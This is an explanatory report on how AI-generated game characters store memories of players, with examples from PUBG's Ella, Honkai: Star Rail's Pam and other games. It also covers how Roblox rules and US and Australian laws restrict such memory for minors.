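# Safety expectations for AI game characters that remember players who are minors

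## How a game character remembers a player

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that no human player controls, such as a shopkeeper or a city guard. For decades, writers composed every line an NPC could speak. When the player presses a button or picks a question from a menu, the game plays the matching line from a dialogue tree, a branching chart of prewritten lines. The tree can contain thousands of lines, but it is finite, so a person can read all of it before the game goes on sale.

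Some games now generate a character's lines with a language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to text. The player can say anything, and the model writes a new reply. Epic Games' online game Fortnite offers both scripted and generated dialogue to the outside developers who build playable "islands" in it. According to Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, developers using the older method set the character's responses by hand. With the newer method, they describe the character, such as a bad-tempered cat that thinks aliens took its owner, and the model writes the lines.

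When a language model writes a character's lines, the studio can no longer read them all in advance, and testers can only sample them. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 research papers on such characters and similar AI agents. They point out that even at the setting meant to remove randomness, a small change in context can change the reply. One of the 42 papers reports that short personality descriptions left gaps, which the model filled with unintended violence.

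A game can also save some of what a player says and give it to the character when the player returns. The player may be a minor, meaning anyone under 18, and may have told the character something private. How much of what the player said reaches the character later depends on how the developer built the memory.

### One exchange, step by step

A player might ask a game's blacksmith where to find iron, either by typing or by speaking. In Fortnite, players speak. According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the company sends the audio to language models it hosts itself and does not store the recording.

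On Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users, the question first goes through a filter, which is software that checks what a player says, or what a character is about to say, and blocks what breaks the rules. Under the policy in Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*, all input to and output from the platform's own AI tools goes through this kind of moderation. Developers who use another company's model must also send the text through Roblox's chat system.

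The game then assembles a prompt, the text the model uses to produce its reply. This step determines what the character can remember, because the model ordinarily has no information about the player beyond what the prompt contains. Part of the prompt is the persona prompt, the developer's instructions about who the character is, what it knows and how it behaves. The sample in Roblox's *TextGenerator*, the reference page for the platform's text tool, describes a beaver that ends every remark by mentioning its unfinished dam. A longer sample in Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a kindly fortune teller who grew up in the desert and recites a haiku if the player mentions deserts.

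The game then adds its current state, such as what the player is carrying and whether the mine has flooded. It also adds the last few turns of the conversation and, if the character has a longer memory, some memory records, which are stored items about this player. The question about iron comes next. Mian and colleagues found persona instructions in 37 of their 42 papers, game state in 29 and recent conversation in 25. Only 13 had any long-term memory.

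The model returns a reply and sometimes an instruction for the game. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives an example in which the city gates open if a player persuades a character that she is worthy of a tournament. A second filter checks the reply before the player gets it. Epic Games' *NPC Persona component* explains that in Fortnite, moderation returns either the original line or a canned replacement. Filters miss things, and most research prototypes don't have them. Mian and colleagues found a safety filter built into the running system in two of 42 papers.

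If the character has a voice, a speech program reads the text aloud (Epic uses one from ElevenLabs). In the studies that timed large models running on remote servers, players waited between 2.6 and 15 seconds for an answer.

### Within one visit, and between visits

A session is one visit to a game, from joining to leaving. Session memory is what a character can recall during that visit and loses when it ends. It is usually the transcript, or a shortened version of it, which the game includes in each new prompt. Roblox's text tool keeps the last 20 messages per user within a session, according to the company's *Text Generation API Beta*, a September 2025 announcement. The tool uses a "context token", a string containing a summary of the conversation so far, which the developer's code sends back with the player's next message. In Fortnite, the model's session clears after every round.

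Cross-session memory is information about earlier conversations that a game saves and loads when the player returns. Roblox closes games with this feature to anyone under 18. Under its rule, a game has cross-session memory if even one character can refer to earlier conversations after the game reloads, even if the player spends only a few minutes with that character and nearly all her time on ordinary gameplay. A game would presumably also qualify if its developer stored a context token and supplied it on the player's next visit.

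Convai's *How long-term memory works* describes one commercial memory system in detail. Convai supplies AI characters for software built in Unity, a widely used game engine. Its system adds to long-term memory only after a session ends, when it goes through the transcript and picks out facts that seem likely to last: names, preferences, completed tasks, and things the user has said about the past. It writes each fact as a short sentence in the third person, such as "The user's name is Jordan." It stores these sentences separately for each pair of user and character, so a baker has no access to what the player told the blacksmith. If a fact from a later session repeats or corrects an old one, the system updates the old record. At the start of the next session, it places the stored facts in the prompt before the character speaks.

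Other developers save more of what players say but do less to sort it. *LLM-Driven NPCs* (Song, 2025) describes a prototype that stores every message with the time and a number for how much the character likes the player, but reloads only the last six rounds of conversation. In a test, the player gave a name inside the game, mentioned asking their father what it meant, and left. When the player returned on the chat app Discord, the character used the name and asked whether they had spoken to their father about it yet. Song expects the character to lose such details after about twenty more rounds because the system has no way to keep the important ones.

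A common remedy is to summarize past encounters. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tests how language models behave over a long series of social encounters. One version of the test condenses each encounter into a summary of 200–300 words, which includes what the character has learned about the other party's likes, dislikes and habits.

As records accumulate, the game has to choose which ones to use. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (Andreasen and Esterle, 2025) describes a system that searches its stored records at every turn. The system converts the player's words and every record into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It fetches the closest matches, generates the reply and saves the new turn. On a desktop gaming PC, the search took less than 0.042 seconds with a thousand entries in the store, and the whole store filled about nine megabytes,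 so storage space gives a game little reason to delete a player's records. Using the records well is harder. Mian and colleagues found that characters routinely contradict themselves even within one session, and that no system in their review stays coherent over many sessions.

Similarity of meaning is often only part of the choice. *Generative Agents* (2023), a study of simulated characters with memories of their own, introduced a score with three parts, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

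score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency favours newer records, and relevance is the similarity just described. For importance, the language model rates each record's "poignancy" from 1 to 10. The original formula allows a different weight for each part, but the released code weights them equally. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this three-part scheme.

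### Game events, conversation summaries and personal facts

What the records contain matters more for a child than how the game finds them.

A game event is something that happened in the game, such as the player delivering five iron bars or losing a duel. The game's own code already has this information and can record it without a language model. Xu (2026), in *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference*, gives a practical reason for keeping the model's prose out of these records. If the character confuses promising a gift with handing it over, or subtracts the same herb from the stock twice, the next trade goes wrong, however natural the dialogue sounds. Logging only events from a fixed list also helps protect privacy, because the code has no place to put a remark about the player's family.

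A language model writes a conversation summary from the transcript of what the player and the character said. The summary can therefore include anything they talked about, unless the developer's instructions exclude some topics and the model follows them.

A personal fact is a statement about the player's life outside the game. Inworld's *Introducing Long-Term Memory*, an early product announcement now marked as outdated by the company, listed the player's preferences, relationships and daily activities among the things worth keeping. A system may also store facts the player never stated outright. The one in *We Are What We Remember* (2026) maintains a picture of the user's state and of the relationship between user and character, revises it between sessions, and uses it to anticipate what the user needs. Such a system could record that a child is lonely even if she never says so.

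Actual systems do not always store these separately. Convai's records put completed tasks next to names and preferences. *MOOM* (2025) describes a design for very long role-play that does separate a running summary of the plot from profiles of the characters. Its forgetting rule lets old records fade unless the conversation keeps using them. Xu notes that a deleted record may still influence the model's internal state, because Xu's system saves computing time by carrying that state forward instead of rebuilding it from the stored text.

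### The blacksmith and the ten-year-old

In an invented example, a ten-year-old girl brings the village blacksmith five iron bars on a Monday and orders a sword. While she waits, she tells him that her dog has died and that she hates school. Neither remark breaks a rule, so the input filter lets both through. The blacksmith says he is sorry and that a good dog is hard to lose. Session memory lets him return to the subject ten minutes later. After she logs off, what he can say the following Monday depends on what the game saved.

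| What the game keeps | What it stores after the first visit | What the blacksmith could say a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Session memory only | Nothing | "Welcome, traveller. What do you need?" |
| Game events | "Player delivered five iron bars and ordered a sword." | "Your sword is ready. That was good iron you brought me." |
| Conversation summaries | "Player ordered a sword. She was sad because her dog had died, and said she hates school. The blacksmith comforted her." | "You were feeling low when we last talked. Is it any better?" |
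| Personal facts | "The player's dog has died." "The player hates school." | "How is it at home without your dog? And is school still so bad?" |

The blacksmith who remembers only game events still recognises the player, and she may well feel that he knows her, even though he remembers nothing about her dog.

The way the game loads its records also affects when the character can mention them. Suppose it has three records, about the iron, the dog and school. A system like Convai's puts all three in the prompt before the girl says hello, so the blacksmith could open by mentioning the dog. A system that searches by meaning alone would retrieve the record about the iron when she asks "Is my sword ready?", but it wouldn't retrieve the one about the dog until she said something similar to it.

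Adding the importance rating can reverse that result. Suppose the model rates the dog's death 9 out of 10, school 5 and the iron 1, and the similarity of each record to her question is 0.25 for the dog, 0.20 for school and 0.70 for the iron. After scaling, the dog gets 1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.1. The iron gets 0 and 1, a total of 1.0, and school gets 0.5 and 0, a total of 0.5. Recency makes no difference because all three records date from the same visit. The dog ranks first, although the girl asked about a sword. These numbers are made up, but a score that gives extra weight to poignant records tends to move a child's grief up the list. The developer could still use the persona prompt to tell the blacksmith never to raise such things himself.

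Anyone who makes, rates or regulates the game therefore has three questions to answer. What may the blacksmith say to her, when she first mentions the dog and when she comes back? What may the game remember about her, within any limits privacy law already sets? What age rating should the game carry, given that nobody can read his lines in advance?

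## Which games have characters that remember, and what they keep

Among released games, the closest documented counterpart to the remembering blacksmith is Ella, an AI teammate in the shooter PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS. Its publisher, KRAFTON, has tested a version of her that remembers personal details players tell her. Other developers use "memory" differently. A character may remember only its own simulated life, or the game may record only that the player has made a friend. For a child, the main difference is whether the game keeps anything the child said.

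### Ella, the teammate in PUBG

In PUBG, a battle royale game, players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. KRAFTON added a mode called Ally Duo, which paired each player with Ella. According to PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026), the beta ran on PC from June 17 to July 1, 2026. Players held down a key to talk to her, and the mode turned off voice chat with everyone else.

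KRAFTON's research lead, Hyunseung Kim, and project manager, Yujeong Son, explained the design in an interview with NVIDIA, the chip company that supplied Ella's language model. A small language model controls what Ella does and says. It runs on the player's PC, along with the speech software, because the cloud models KRAFTON tried responded too slowly for live play. Conventional game code handles reflexes such as aiming, so Ella can shoot back without waiting for the model.

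The team trained Ella not to rely on memory for facts about the current match. To check her ammunition, for example, she queries the game, which returns the current figure as text. Her long-term memory holds a record of her earlier matches with the player and a profile containing the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots and any personal details the player has shared.

Kim and Son gave examples from playtests. One player asked Ella to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match onward she found it without being asked again. Another mentioned their name once and heard her use it in the following match. Kim and Son said such moments led players to treat her as an ongoing teammate. The next match can be in the same session, so these examples alone don't show that Ella remembers across sessions, but NVIDIA says in its introduction to the interview that she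 does.

It is less clear what Ella remembered in the beta. Kim and Son were answering a question about the version KRAFTON had shown at the CES trade show earlier in the year, and the patch notes don't mention memory. AllThings.How's hands-on guide, *PUBG Ally Duo*, reports that the beta's Ella refused to talk about anything outside the match. That would discourage a child from confiding in her, but the game could still save a remark about a dead dog that she declined to discuss, particularly if a separate program goes through the transcript afterwards, as Convai's does.

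The patch notes link to a safety statement, KRAFTON's *Safe and Responsible AI, Ally* (2026). Most of it concerns what Ella may say. She must not produce explicit sexual content or encourage self-harm, and she should direct players to professional help if their wellbeing may be at risk. She should also distinguish combat talk from real threats, since players of a shooter often talk about killing. KRAFTON concedes that she may occasionally break these guidelines.

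KRAFTON promises that Ella does not collect or share "sensitive personal information", such as contact details, home addresses, location data and account credentials. All four could help a stranger find a player or get into an account. The examples don't include things like the death of a pet or trouble at school. The statement also has no rule on how long Ella keeps a memory or how a player can erase one. KRAFTON's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has a section on retaining and deleting personal information, but it is a general policy that took effect five months before the beta.

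To enter the mode, a player needed an NVIDIA graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory and a particular Windows setting, and had to accept the terms of service. The patch notes list no minimum age. The hardware requirement probably kept many children out, but a 14-year-old with a good gaming PC could have entered unless the terms of service set an age limit.

NVIDIA's *PUBG Ally AI Teammate Beta Available Now* says the two weeks would let KRAFTON collect feedback to guide its future AI agents. Kim was due to present lessons from the live deployment on November 10, according to the AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

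### Memories that players can read

Fables, which develops the role-playing game Friends & Fables, announced in October 2025 that the game's AI characters would now remember their last interactions with a player even after a long gap (Fables, 2025). The game tags each memory with the characters who should have it. When the player talks to one of them, the game fetches that character's 20 most recent memories and passes them to a planning step. The player can read the memories in a tab on the character's sheet and the plan under the character's "thoughts".

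This method chooses memories by recency alone. If the blacksmith worked this way, the model would receive the memory of the dog's death every time the girl spoke to him, even when she only wanted her sword, until 20 newer memories had displaced it. After that, he could no longer bring it up, however sad it was, although the game might still store it. The memory tab would let the girl or a parent see that he knew about the death. To take the remark back, she would also need a way to delete it.

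KRAFTON's life simulator inZOI also lets players read a character's thoughts, but the character's memories are of its own life. The game went on sale in early access on March 28, 2025. Players run the lives of simulated people called Zois and can turn on an AI version called Smart Zoi. According to NVIDIA, a language model a quarter the size of Ella's runs on the player's PC and controls a Smart Zoi's actions and thoughts. At the end of each day, the Zoi adjusts its schedule based on what happened to it. The player can read its thoughts as they form and type instructions that change its actions or life goals.

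Inzoi's director, known as Kjun, said that Smart Zois form inner thoughts about situations they have experienced, according to PC Gamer's *Inzoi is creating a newfangled life sim NPC*. A Zoi might remember a quarrel with a neighbour. NVIDIA describes an effect that carries over from one simulated day to the next, which is different from carrying over between play sessions.

NVIDIA's *Generative AI for Games* slides list a Smart Zoi's memory among the things players can customize in ordinary language. A child could write her own troubles at home into a Zoi's memory, and some children probably would, since life simulators invite players to recreate their families. She would have put the information there deliberately and would know it was there, whereas Ella's profile comes from remarks a player makes in passing.

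### A conductor who listens to troubles

In 2026 the Chinese studio miHoYo gave an AI voice to Pam, the train conductor in its role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, in the game's third-anniversary update. Pam answers questions about the story and how to strengthen the player's team. She also runs a ten-question quiz that players report gets harder when they do well. *miHoYo is building a new moat*, an article on the trade site Youxi Chaguan, adds that players can share everyday worries with Pam, and that she tries to offer patient, measured comfort when they confide personal troubles.

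According to the article, whose writer tried the feature, Pam can remember parts of a player's previous conversations. It isn't clear whether that means conversations from ten minutes ago or from last week. If it means last week, Pam would resemble the blacksmith more than Ella does, because Pam invites the kind of talk that Ella turns away. The two cases also show that a studio decides separately which topics a character will discuss and what the game will save.

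Pam's conversations probably leave the player's device. According to Youxi Chaguan, students who attended a miHoYo briefing at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote on social media that the company had built a computing cluster that could serve tens of millions of users at once. Youxi Chaguan also speculates that players' conversations with Pam could help improve future models, but miHoYo may have no such plan.

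### Friendship without a transcript

NetEase released Where Winds Meet, a free martial-arts game set in 10th-century China, worldwide on November 14, 2025 (NetEase Games, *Free-to-Play Open-World Wuxia ARPG Where Winds Meet Launches Worldwide Today*, 2025). Soon afterwards, about 190,000 people were playing at once on the PC store Steam alone, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. Writers scripted most of the dialogue. But according to AllThings.How, some characters open a chat window where the player can type anything and a language model answers.

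Each of these chats is a kind of puzzle. AllThings.How describes a guard, Zhao Dali, whom the player has to lead from despair to determination, and another character, Li Laizuo, whom the player has to persuade to carry out orders he dislikes. A player who succeeds keeps receiving gifts. The game must therefore record the friendship, which is the same kind of game event as the delivery of five iron bars. The gifts are not evidence that the character can recall the conversation.

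That distinction matters because of what players type into these windows. One player convinced Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support and then told him that the baby had died. If the game saves only the friendship, the player gets a gift on the next visit. Zhao Dali could instead greet the player by mourning the baby if the game also saved a summary of the conversation.

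The feature was also hard to examine before release. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature* reports that the characters would only repeat set lines in the pre-release global version its reviewer had access to.

### Ten questions and a verdict

AI Interrogation, a Roblox game by a solo developer, gives the player ten tries to get a confession out of a suspect by typing questions into a terminal. The suspect stops talking if the player is too harsh and lies if the player is too kind. After ten failed tries, the suspect goes free. The statistics page RoRizz's *AI Interrogation* (2026) gives the game's creation date as August 7, 2026, and lists 2.8 million visits by late that month, with 3,400 people playing at the time of the count. Visits include repeat visits, so fewer than 2.8 million people have played.

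The suspect has to remember the interrogation while it lasts, but the game has no obvious need to save anything about the player afterwards. Ten questions and ten answers make 20 messages, the most that Roblox's own text tool keeps within a session. If the game uses that tool, the suspect could remember the whole interrogation but nothing more.

The developer can still bring players back with a new mystery every day, whereas a returning player in the blacksmith's game might look forward to being recognised. The format also leaves less room for confidences, since every remark about a dead dog uses up one of the ten tries. But a player can still share them, and the format doesn't guarantee that the game discards what she types.

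### Memory engines for studios

Studios can use another company's tools to give characters memory. On October 29, 2026, Studio Atelico opened early access to a toolkit that adds AI characters with memories to games built in three widely used game engines, according to Creative Bloq's *Atelico AI Engine for Unreal Engine, Godot and Unity*. The toolkit runs on the player's own hardware. In Atelico's demonstration, a player offers a shopkeeper some coins for a sword. The shopkeeper remembers that the same player offered more the day before, and raises the price. Atelico did not name a game that uses the toolkit.

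The shopkeeper needs to remember only one number, which the game's code could store without keeping any conversation. Each studio using the toolkit decides whether to store more than that. Creative Bloq's reporter raised a game design problem instead, that a shopkeeper who never forgets might keep raising the price until the player can't finish the game.

NVIDIA sells studios a more basic component: embedding models that help a character recall past interactions. They are part of its ACE collection, which also supplied the models for Ella and the Smart Zois. An embedding model doesn't determine what the game stores or when to delete it, so a studio that uses one has to write those rules itself.

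Inworld, whose early memory product the previous section covered, offered more control over the character. Bye interviewed the company's technical creative director in June 2023 for *Inworld.ai for Dynamic NPC Characters with Knowledge, Memory, & Robust Narrative Controls*. At the time, Inworld advertised "configurable safety" along with memory. The director said that a studio tells Inworld what a character should know, and Inworld makes sure the character sticks to it, "more or less". Bye had tested this on an owl built to talk about redwood forests. When he asked it about the meaning of the universe, it returned to the subject of redwoods.

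That kind of control would help a studio keep a character away from adult subjects. It doesn't determine what the game saves about a child, because the owl can talk only about redwoods and still receive everything the child says. Controls for young players would also have to set whether memory is on for a 12-year-old, who can read it, and when it expires. None of the features described for these three products does that.

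### What the examples have in common

The table covers the six games. A dash means that the sources cited above don't give the information.

| Game and character | Launch | Where the model runs | What the game or character keeps | What the player can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS, Ella | June 17, 2026; beta ended July 1 | Player's PC | In playtests: name, habits, personal details, past matches | — |
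| Friends & Fables, AI characters | Memory update in October 2025 | — | Past interactions; the latest 20 reach the character | Can read memories and plans |
| inZOI, Smart Zois | March 28, 2025 (early access) | Player's PC | The Zoi's own experiences, from one simulated day to the next | Can read thoughts and customize memory |
| Honkai: Star Rail, Pam | 2026 | Probably miHoYo's servers | Parts of earlier conversations, for an unknown time | — |
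| Where Winds Meet, AI characters | November 14, 2025 | — | Friendships that bring gifts | — |
| AI Interrogation, suspects | August 7, 2026 | — | No memory documented beyond the ten tries | — |

Two of the six, Ella and the characters of Friends & Fables, have a documented memory of the player that lasts beyond a session. Pam might be a third. Ella's mode closed in July, and the June beta may not have included the memory. The six are only examples and leave out player-made add-ons for Minecraft and Skyrim, among others, so the count is weak evidence of how common such characters are.

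It is harder to establish how many of the two are open to minors, because that depends on each game's age rating, its terms of service and any age check before the conversation starts, and the descriptions of these characters don't cover all three. PUBG's published entry requirements contain no minimum age, which suggests that minors may have been able to take part but doesn't show that any did.

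None of the makers' documents cited here is a memory policy that states what a character saves about a player, for how long, and how to erase it. KRAFTON's safety statement comes closest, with its four examples of information Ella does not collect. The memory tab that Fables gives players is more practical, because a parent can check a list of actual memories more easily than a company's promise.

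Roblox's age rule and Fortnite's resets between rounds already partly determine what characters in games on those platforms can remember about children. Neither applies to games that studios publish on their own, where the developer decides, within the law, what a character remembers about a child.

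## The view that remembering characters should be for adults only

Roblox allows characters that remember players between visits only in games restricted to players 18 and over. Lawmakers have proposed or passed similar limits for companion chatbots, which several US states define as chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Only some of those limits would cover the blacksmith.

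### The argument for an age limit

Supporters of an adults-only rule think some kinds of harm build up over a relationship, and that memory lets a relationship with a character continue from one visit to the next. For example, a girl might tell a blacksmith character on Monday that her dog has died, and he comforts her. On Tuesday he asks whether school was any better. Three weeks later she logs on to tell him about her day before she tells her parents. Every line could pass a filter that checks one line at a time, but the three weeks as a whole might still worry anyone who cares about her. Whether remembering makes a character more harmful is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from companion apps rather than games.

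Nobody can read all the conversations, either. Suppose 100,000 players a day each get 20 replies from the blacksmith. At five seconds a reply, reading them all would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. If one reply in 100,000 were unacceptable and got past the filter, up to 20 players a day would see such a reply. Common Sense Media's *Generative AI Chatbots*, an assessment of chatbots in general by a US group that advises families on technology, concludes that there is no foolproof way to stop them from producing harmful content.

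This second argument is weak support for a rule about memory, because a character that remembers nothing can also say something terrible. Taken alone, it would justify keeping minors away from all unscripted dialogue, a restriction Roblox does not impose.

The third argument is that memory is easy to check. A reviewer can tell the blacksmith a name, leave the game, come back and ask him for it, whereas checking whether a child has grown too attached to him would require reading the conversations and knowing the child. Roblox told developers in September 2025 that it would judge games by their design and the developer's instructions to the model, not by individual replies, which developers can't control. An age limit on a feature suits that approach. The reviewer's test is imperfect, though, because a character that fails to produce the name may still have a record of it.

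Supporters can add that a child loses little by waiting until adulthood. As long as the developer offers a version in which the blacksmith forgets, the girl can still order her sword and talk to him while he makes it.

### Roblox's rule

Roblox labels games that only adults can play "Restricted". As of July 2026, its policy gave this label to any game with either of two features.

One is open-ended AI conversation as the game's main theme or purpose, with no time limit. Roblox's example is "Your AI friend", a game in which players only talk to one AI character. Because of the wording about a time limit, a game like AI Interrogation, which has a limit of ten tries, might not get the label.

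The other is cross-session memory, which makes the whole game Restricted even if, as in Roblox's example, only one character has it.

Developers apply the rule to themselves by filling in a questionnaire. They must declare any AI that responds to players' text, voice, images or avatar movements. In a separate question, they report whether they use extended AI interaction, Roblox's term for either of the two features. The answer is the same whether the model comes from Roblox or another company.

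A game with neither feature can carry a lower label if the AI's output fits that label. Roblox instructs its own model to write for all ages and avoid content such as horror, though the model can generate weapons in games labelled for mild violence or above. Developers who use another company's model must make sure themselves that its output fits the label.

Two more duties apply whatever the label. Players must see a notice, at the start and throughout the session, that they are talking to an AI. The game must also direct players who want medical or professional advice to an authoritative source, and the AI must encourage anyone who expresses thoughts of self-harm or shows signs of a mental health crisis to seek support. A ten-year-old's remark that her dog has died probably doesn't meet either condition, so the blacksmith could answer it in character.

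Roblox developed the rule in stages. Before September 2025, developers could use its text tool only in games labelled Moderate or Restricted. Roblox then opened the tool to games at every level and, in the same announcement, limited extended interaction to adults. At that point the term meant ongoing, unlimited conversation. It covered games in which players spent most of their time talking to an AI character, but not those with brief talks during ordinary play. Developers who didn't retake the questionnaire by September 30 risked moderation and reduced visibility on the platform.

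The first version of Roblox's policy had no rule about memory between sessions. By July 2026 the policy had one, so a game with brief conversations that was acceptable the year before could now be adults-only because one character remembered them. Roblox gives the same short reason for both features, that such games may not be suitable for younger users, and cites no study.

In June 2026 Roblox also began sorting players under 16 into two kinds of account. Roblox Kids accounts, for ages 5 to 8, can open only games labelled Minimal or Mild, according to the Video Games Industry Memo. Roblox Select accounts, for ages 9 to 15, can also open games labelled Moderate, according to ChatAI's *Roblox Is Using AI to Estimate Kids' Ages and Restrict Chat Access* (2026). Players aged 16 and 17 can use most of the platform but can't open 18+ content, according to the Memo. Restricted games are therefore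 closed to all minors. The AI rule would let a blacksmith who forgets players appear even in a game for six-year-olds, although Roblox also selects which games the younger accounts can open.

### Companion chatbots and toys

Common Sense Media goes further than Roblox and has advised since 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. The advice is about companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, so applying it to a village blacksmith in a game extends it. A character like Pam, the train conductor who listens to players' troubles, is closer to the companions the advice covers.

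The *GUARD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would turn similar advice into federal law by requiring companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026. According to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), parents whose children had died or harmed themselves at the direction of chatbots watched the vote.

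The version that reached the Senate calendar on May 11 defines an AI companion as a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". The chatbot must also show lasting affection for the user, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or both present a persistent character and hold itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

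The bill's phrase "fictional character" covers game characters, and the bill has no exemption for video games. It does exclude software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. A blacksmith character who could discuss only metal and swords might qualify for that exclusion, but one who could console a child about her dog would not. The penalty would be up to $250,000 for each violation, and the law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

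Civil-liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The digital-rights group EFF accepts that the revised definition is narrower than the original but finds it unclear in borderline cases. It also objects that the permitted age checks depend on a person's real-world identity, for example through financial records or a verified app-store account. In late October, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

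Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law on October 28, 2026, that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law's text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists features that a company may offer only to users it has established to be adults. One is the use of "matters personal to the user" that the company's AI learned from that user more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. The same clause covers information about the user's health and well-being. New York's adults-only rule for personal memories is much like Roblox's, but it treats a personal memory, such as the player's dog, differently from a game memory, such as the player's iron.

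The law covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. It has exceptions for customer service, research or technical help, and a business's internal tools, but not for video games. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Another clause could affect games even more than the one on memory. It bars output suggesting that the AI is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Read literally, that rules out almost any human character in a fantasy village, such as a blacksmith, because these characters normally talk as if they were alive. According to Levy, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.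 The attorney general can issue rules, which might settle how the clause applies to fiction.

Common Sense Media helped develop the New York bill, according to the New York State Senate, and its founder, Jim Steyer, called the bill the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. The law still lets minors keep using chatbots that lack the listed features, so the group evidently supports legislation that falls short of its own advice.

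California's governor signed Senate Bill 867, which pauses AI chatbot toys, on September 10, 2026. The bill bans the manufacture and sale of any toy that includes a companion chatbot and expires on January 1, 2031, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The ban starts on January 1, 2027, according to Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). It covers sales to anyone, including adults.

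This law defines a toy as a physical product "for use in play by children under 16 years of age". Selling a plastic figure with the blacksmith inside would be illegal in California if he counted as a companion chatbot. The ban doesn't cover the same character in a downloaded game. The law also keeps an exemption from an earlier California statute, SB 243, for some game characters that talk only about the game.

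The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, cited research in which AI toys talked about sexually explicit topics and told children where to find knives and matches. Those findings are about toys, and about what they said rather than what they remembered. Padilla's earlier version of the bill would have covered toys for anyone under 18. The charity Children Now sponsored the bill, and the California Retailers Association was among its opponents, according to the California Legislature.

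Australia's rule is different from these laws, though it is often mentioned alongside them. Industry groups, including the games industry's association, drafted codes that eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, enforces. The codes for games and chatbots took effect on March 9, 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) describes penalties of up to A$49.5 million for companies that defy a direction to comply.

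eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) sets three conditions for an "AI companion chatbot feature". It uses machine learning to let a user produce material, it simulates a friendship or intimate relationship through human-like conversation, and it carries a real risk of generating restricted material, such as pornography or material on self-harm. Memory is not among the conditions. A company can therefore comply by preventing the restricted material or by checking ages, as eSafety has said, and it must also provide crisis and mental health information.

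Online multiplayer games come under eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025). If a game has a companion feature, its provider must separately assess how likely the feature is to generate each of five kinds of restricted material, and the results determine which safeguards the game needs. Providers of games classified R18+ in Australia must check players' ages where feasible, whether or not the games contain AI. A single-player game would probably come under eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), which has a separate category for services that mainly offer classified computer games and doesn't require their providers to assess risk. If the blacksmith's filters made restricted material very unlikely, he wouldn't count as a companion feature, even if he remembered the girl's dog for years.

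### The blacksmith under three rules

Roblox's policy, New York's law and the GUARD Act would each restrict some version of the blacksmith. The table shows how their wording would likely apply to a ten-year-old player, assuming that the blacksmith can talk about anything and that the game is mainly about something other than talking to him.

| What the game keeps | Roblox (July 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | GUARD Act (bill) |
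|---|---|---|---|
| Session memory only | Open to her | He may recall the dog within the session | Possibly adults-only, because he responds to her grief |
| Game events | Depends on how the game recorded them | He may recall the iron | Possibly adults-only, for the same reason |
| Conversation summaries | Adults-only | He may not use the parts about her dog or school | Probably adults-only |
| Personal facts | Adults-only | He may not use them | Probably adults-only |

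New York's other clauses would still limit how he talks in every version. For example, he could not ask about her feelings unprompted, even ten minutes after she had mentioned the dog.

Roblox's rule covers saving the context of a player's earlier interactions with AI, and it is hard to tell whether the record of the iron falls under it. If the girl hands over the bars through an ordinary trading window, the record looks like the saved progress games have always kept. If she arranges the order by talking to the blacksmith, the record preserves part of an AI conversation, and a cautious developer would label the game Restricted.

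### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that a game may get the same label whether its characters remember a quest or a player's confession. The label also gives developers no reason to choose the safer kind of memory, because once a game is Restricted for having a blacksmith who remembers an order, saving the player's secrets too doesn't raise its age limit.

Supporters can reply that the two are hard to separate in practice. If a language model writes the summary of a conversation, a developer can tell it to leave out personal matters, but somebody would have to read many players' records to check whether it had left them out. This reply is convincing for summaries but much less so for records that the game's own code writes from a fixed list of events, because a reviewer can read the whole list in advance. Roblox could make an exception for such records and keep its rule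 almost as clear.

Developers also raised objections in replies to Roblox's September 2025 announcement. One complained that most people would use the tool to build assistants, which would immediately make their games Restricted. Another doubted that assistants would trigger that rating. A third described a role-playing game in which an AI game master decides how the world reacts. If the player threatens an evil king, the AI might have the king send a spy. The player talks to AI characters only briefly but interacts with the AI throughout the game, and the developer asked whether that was extended interaction.

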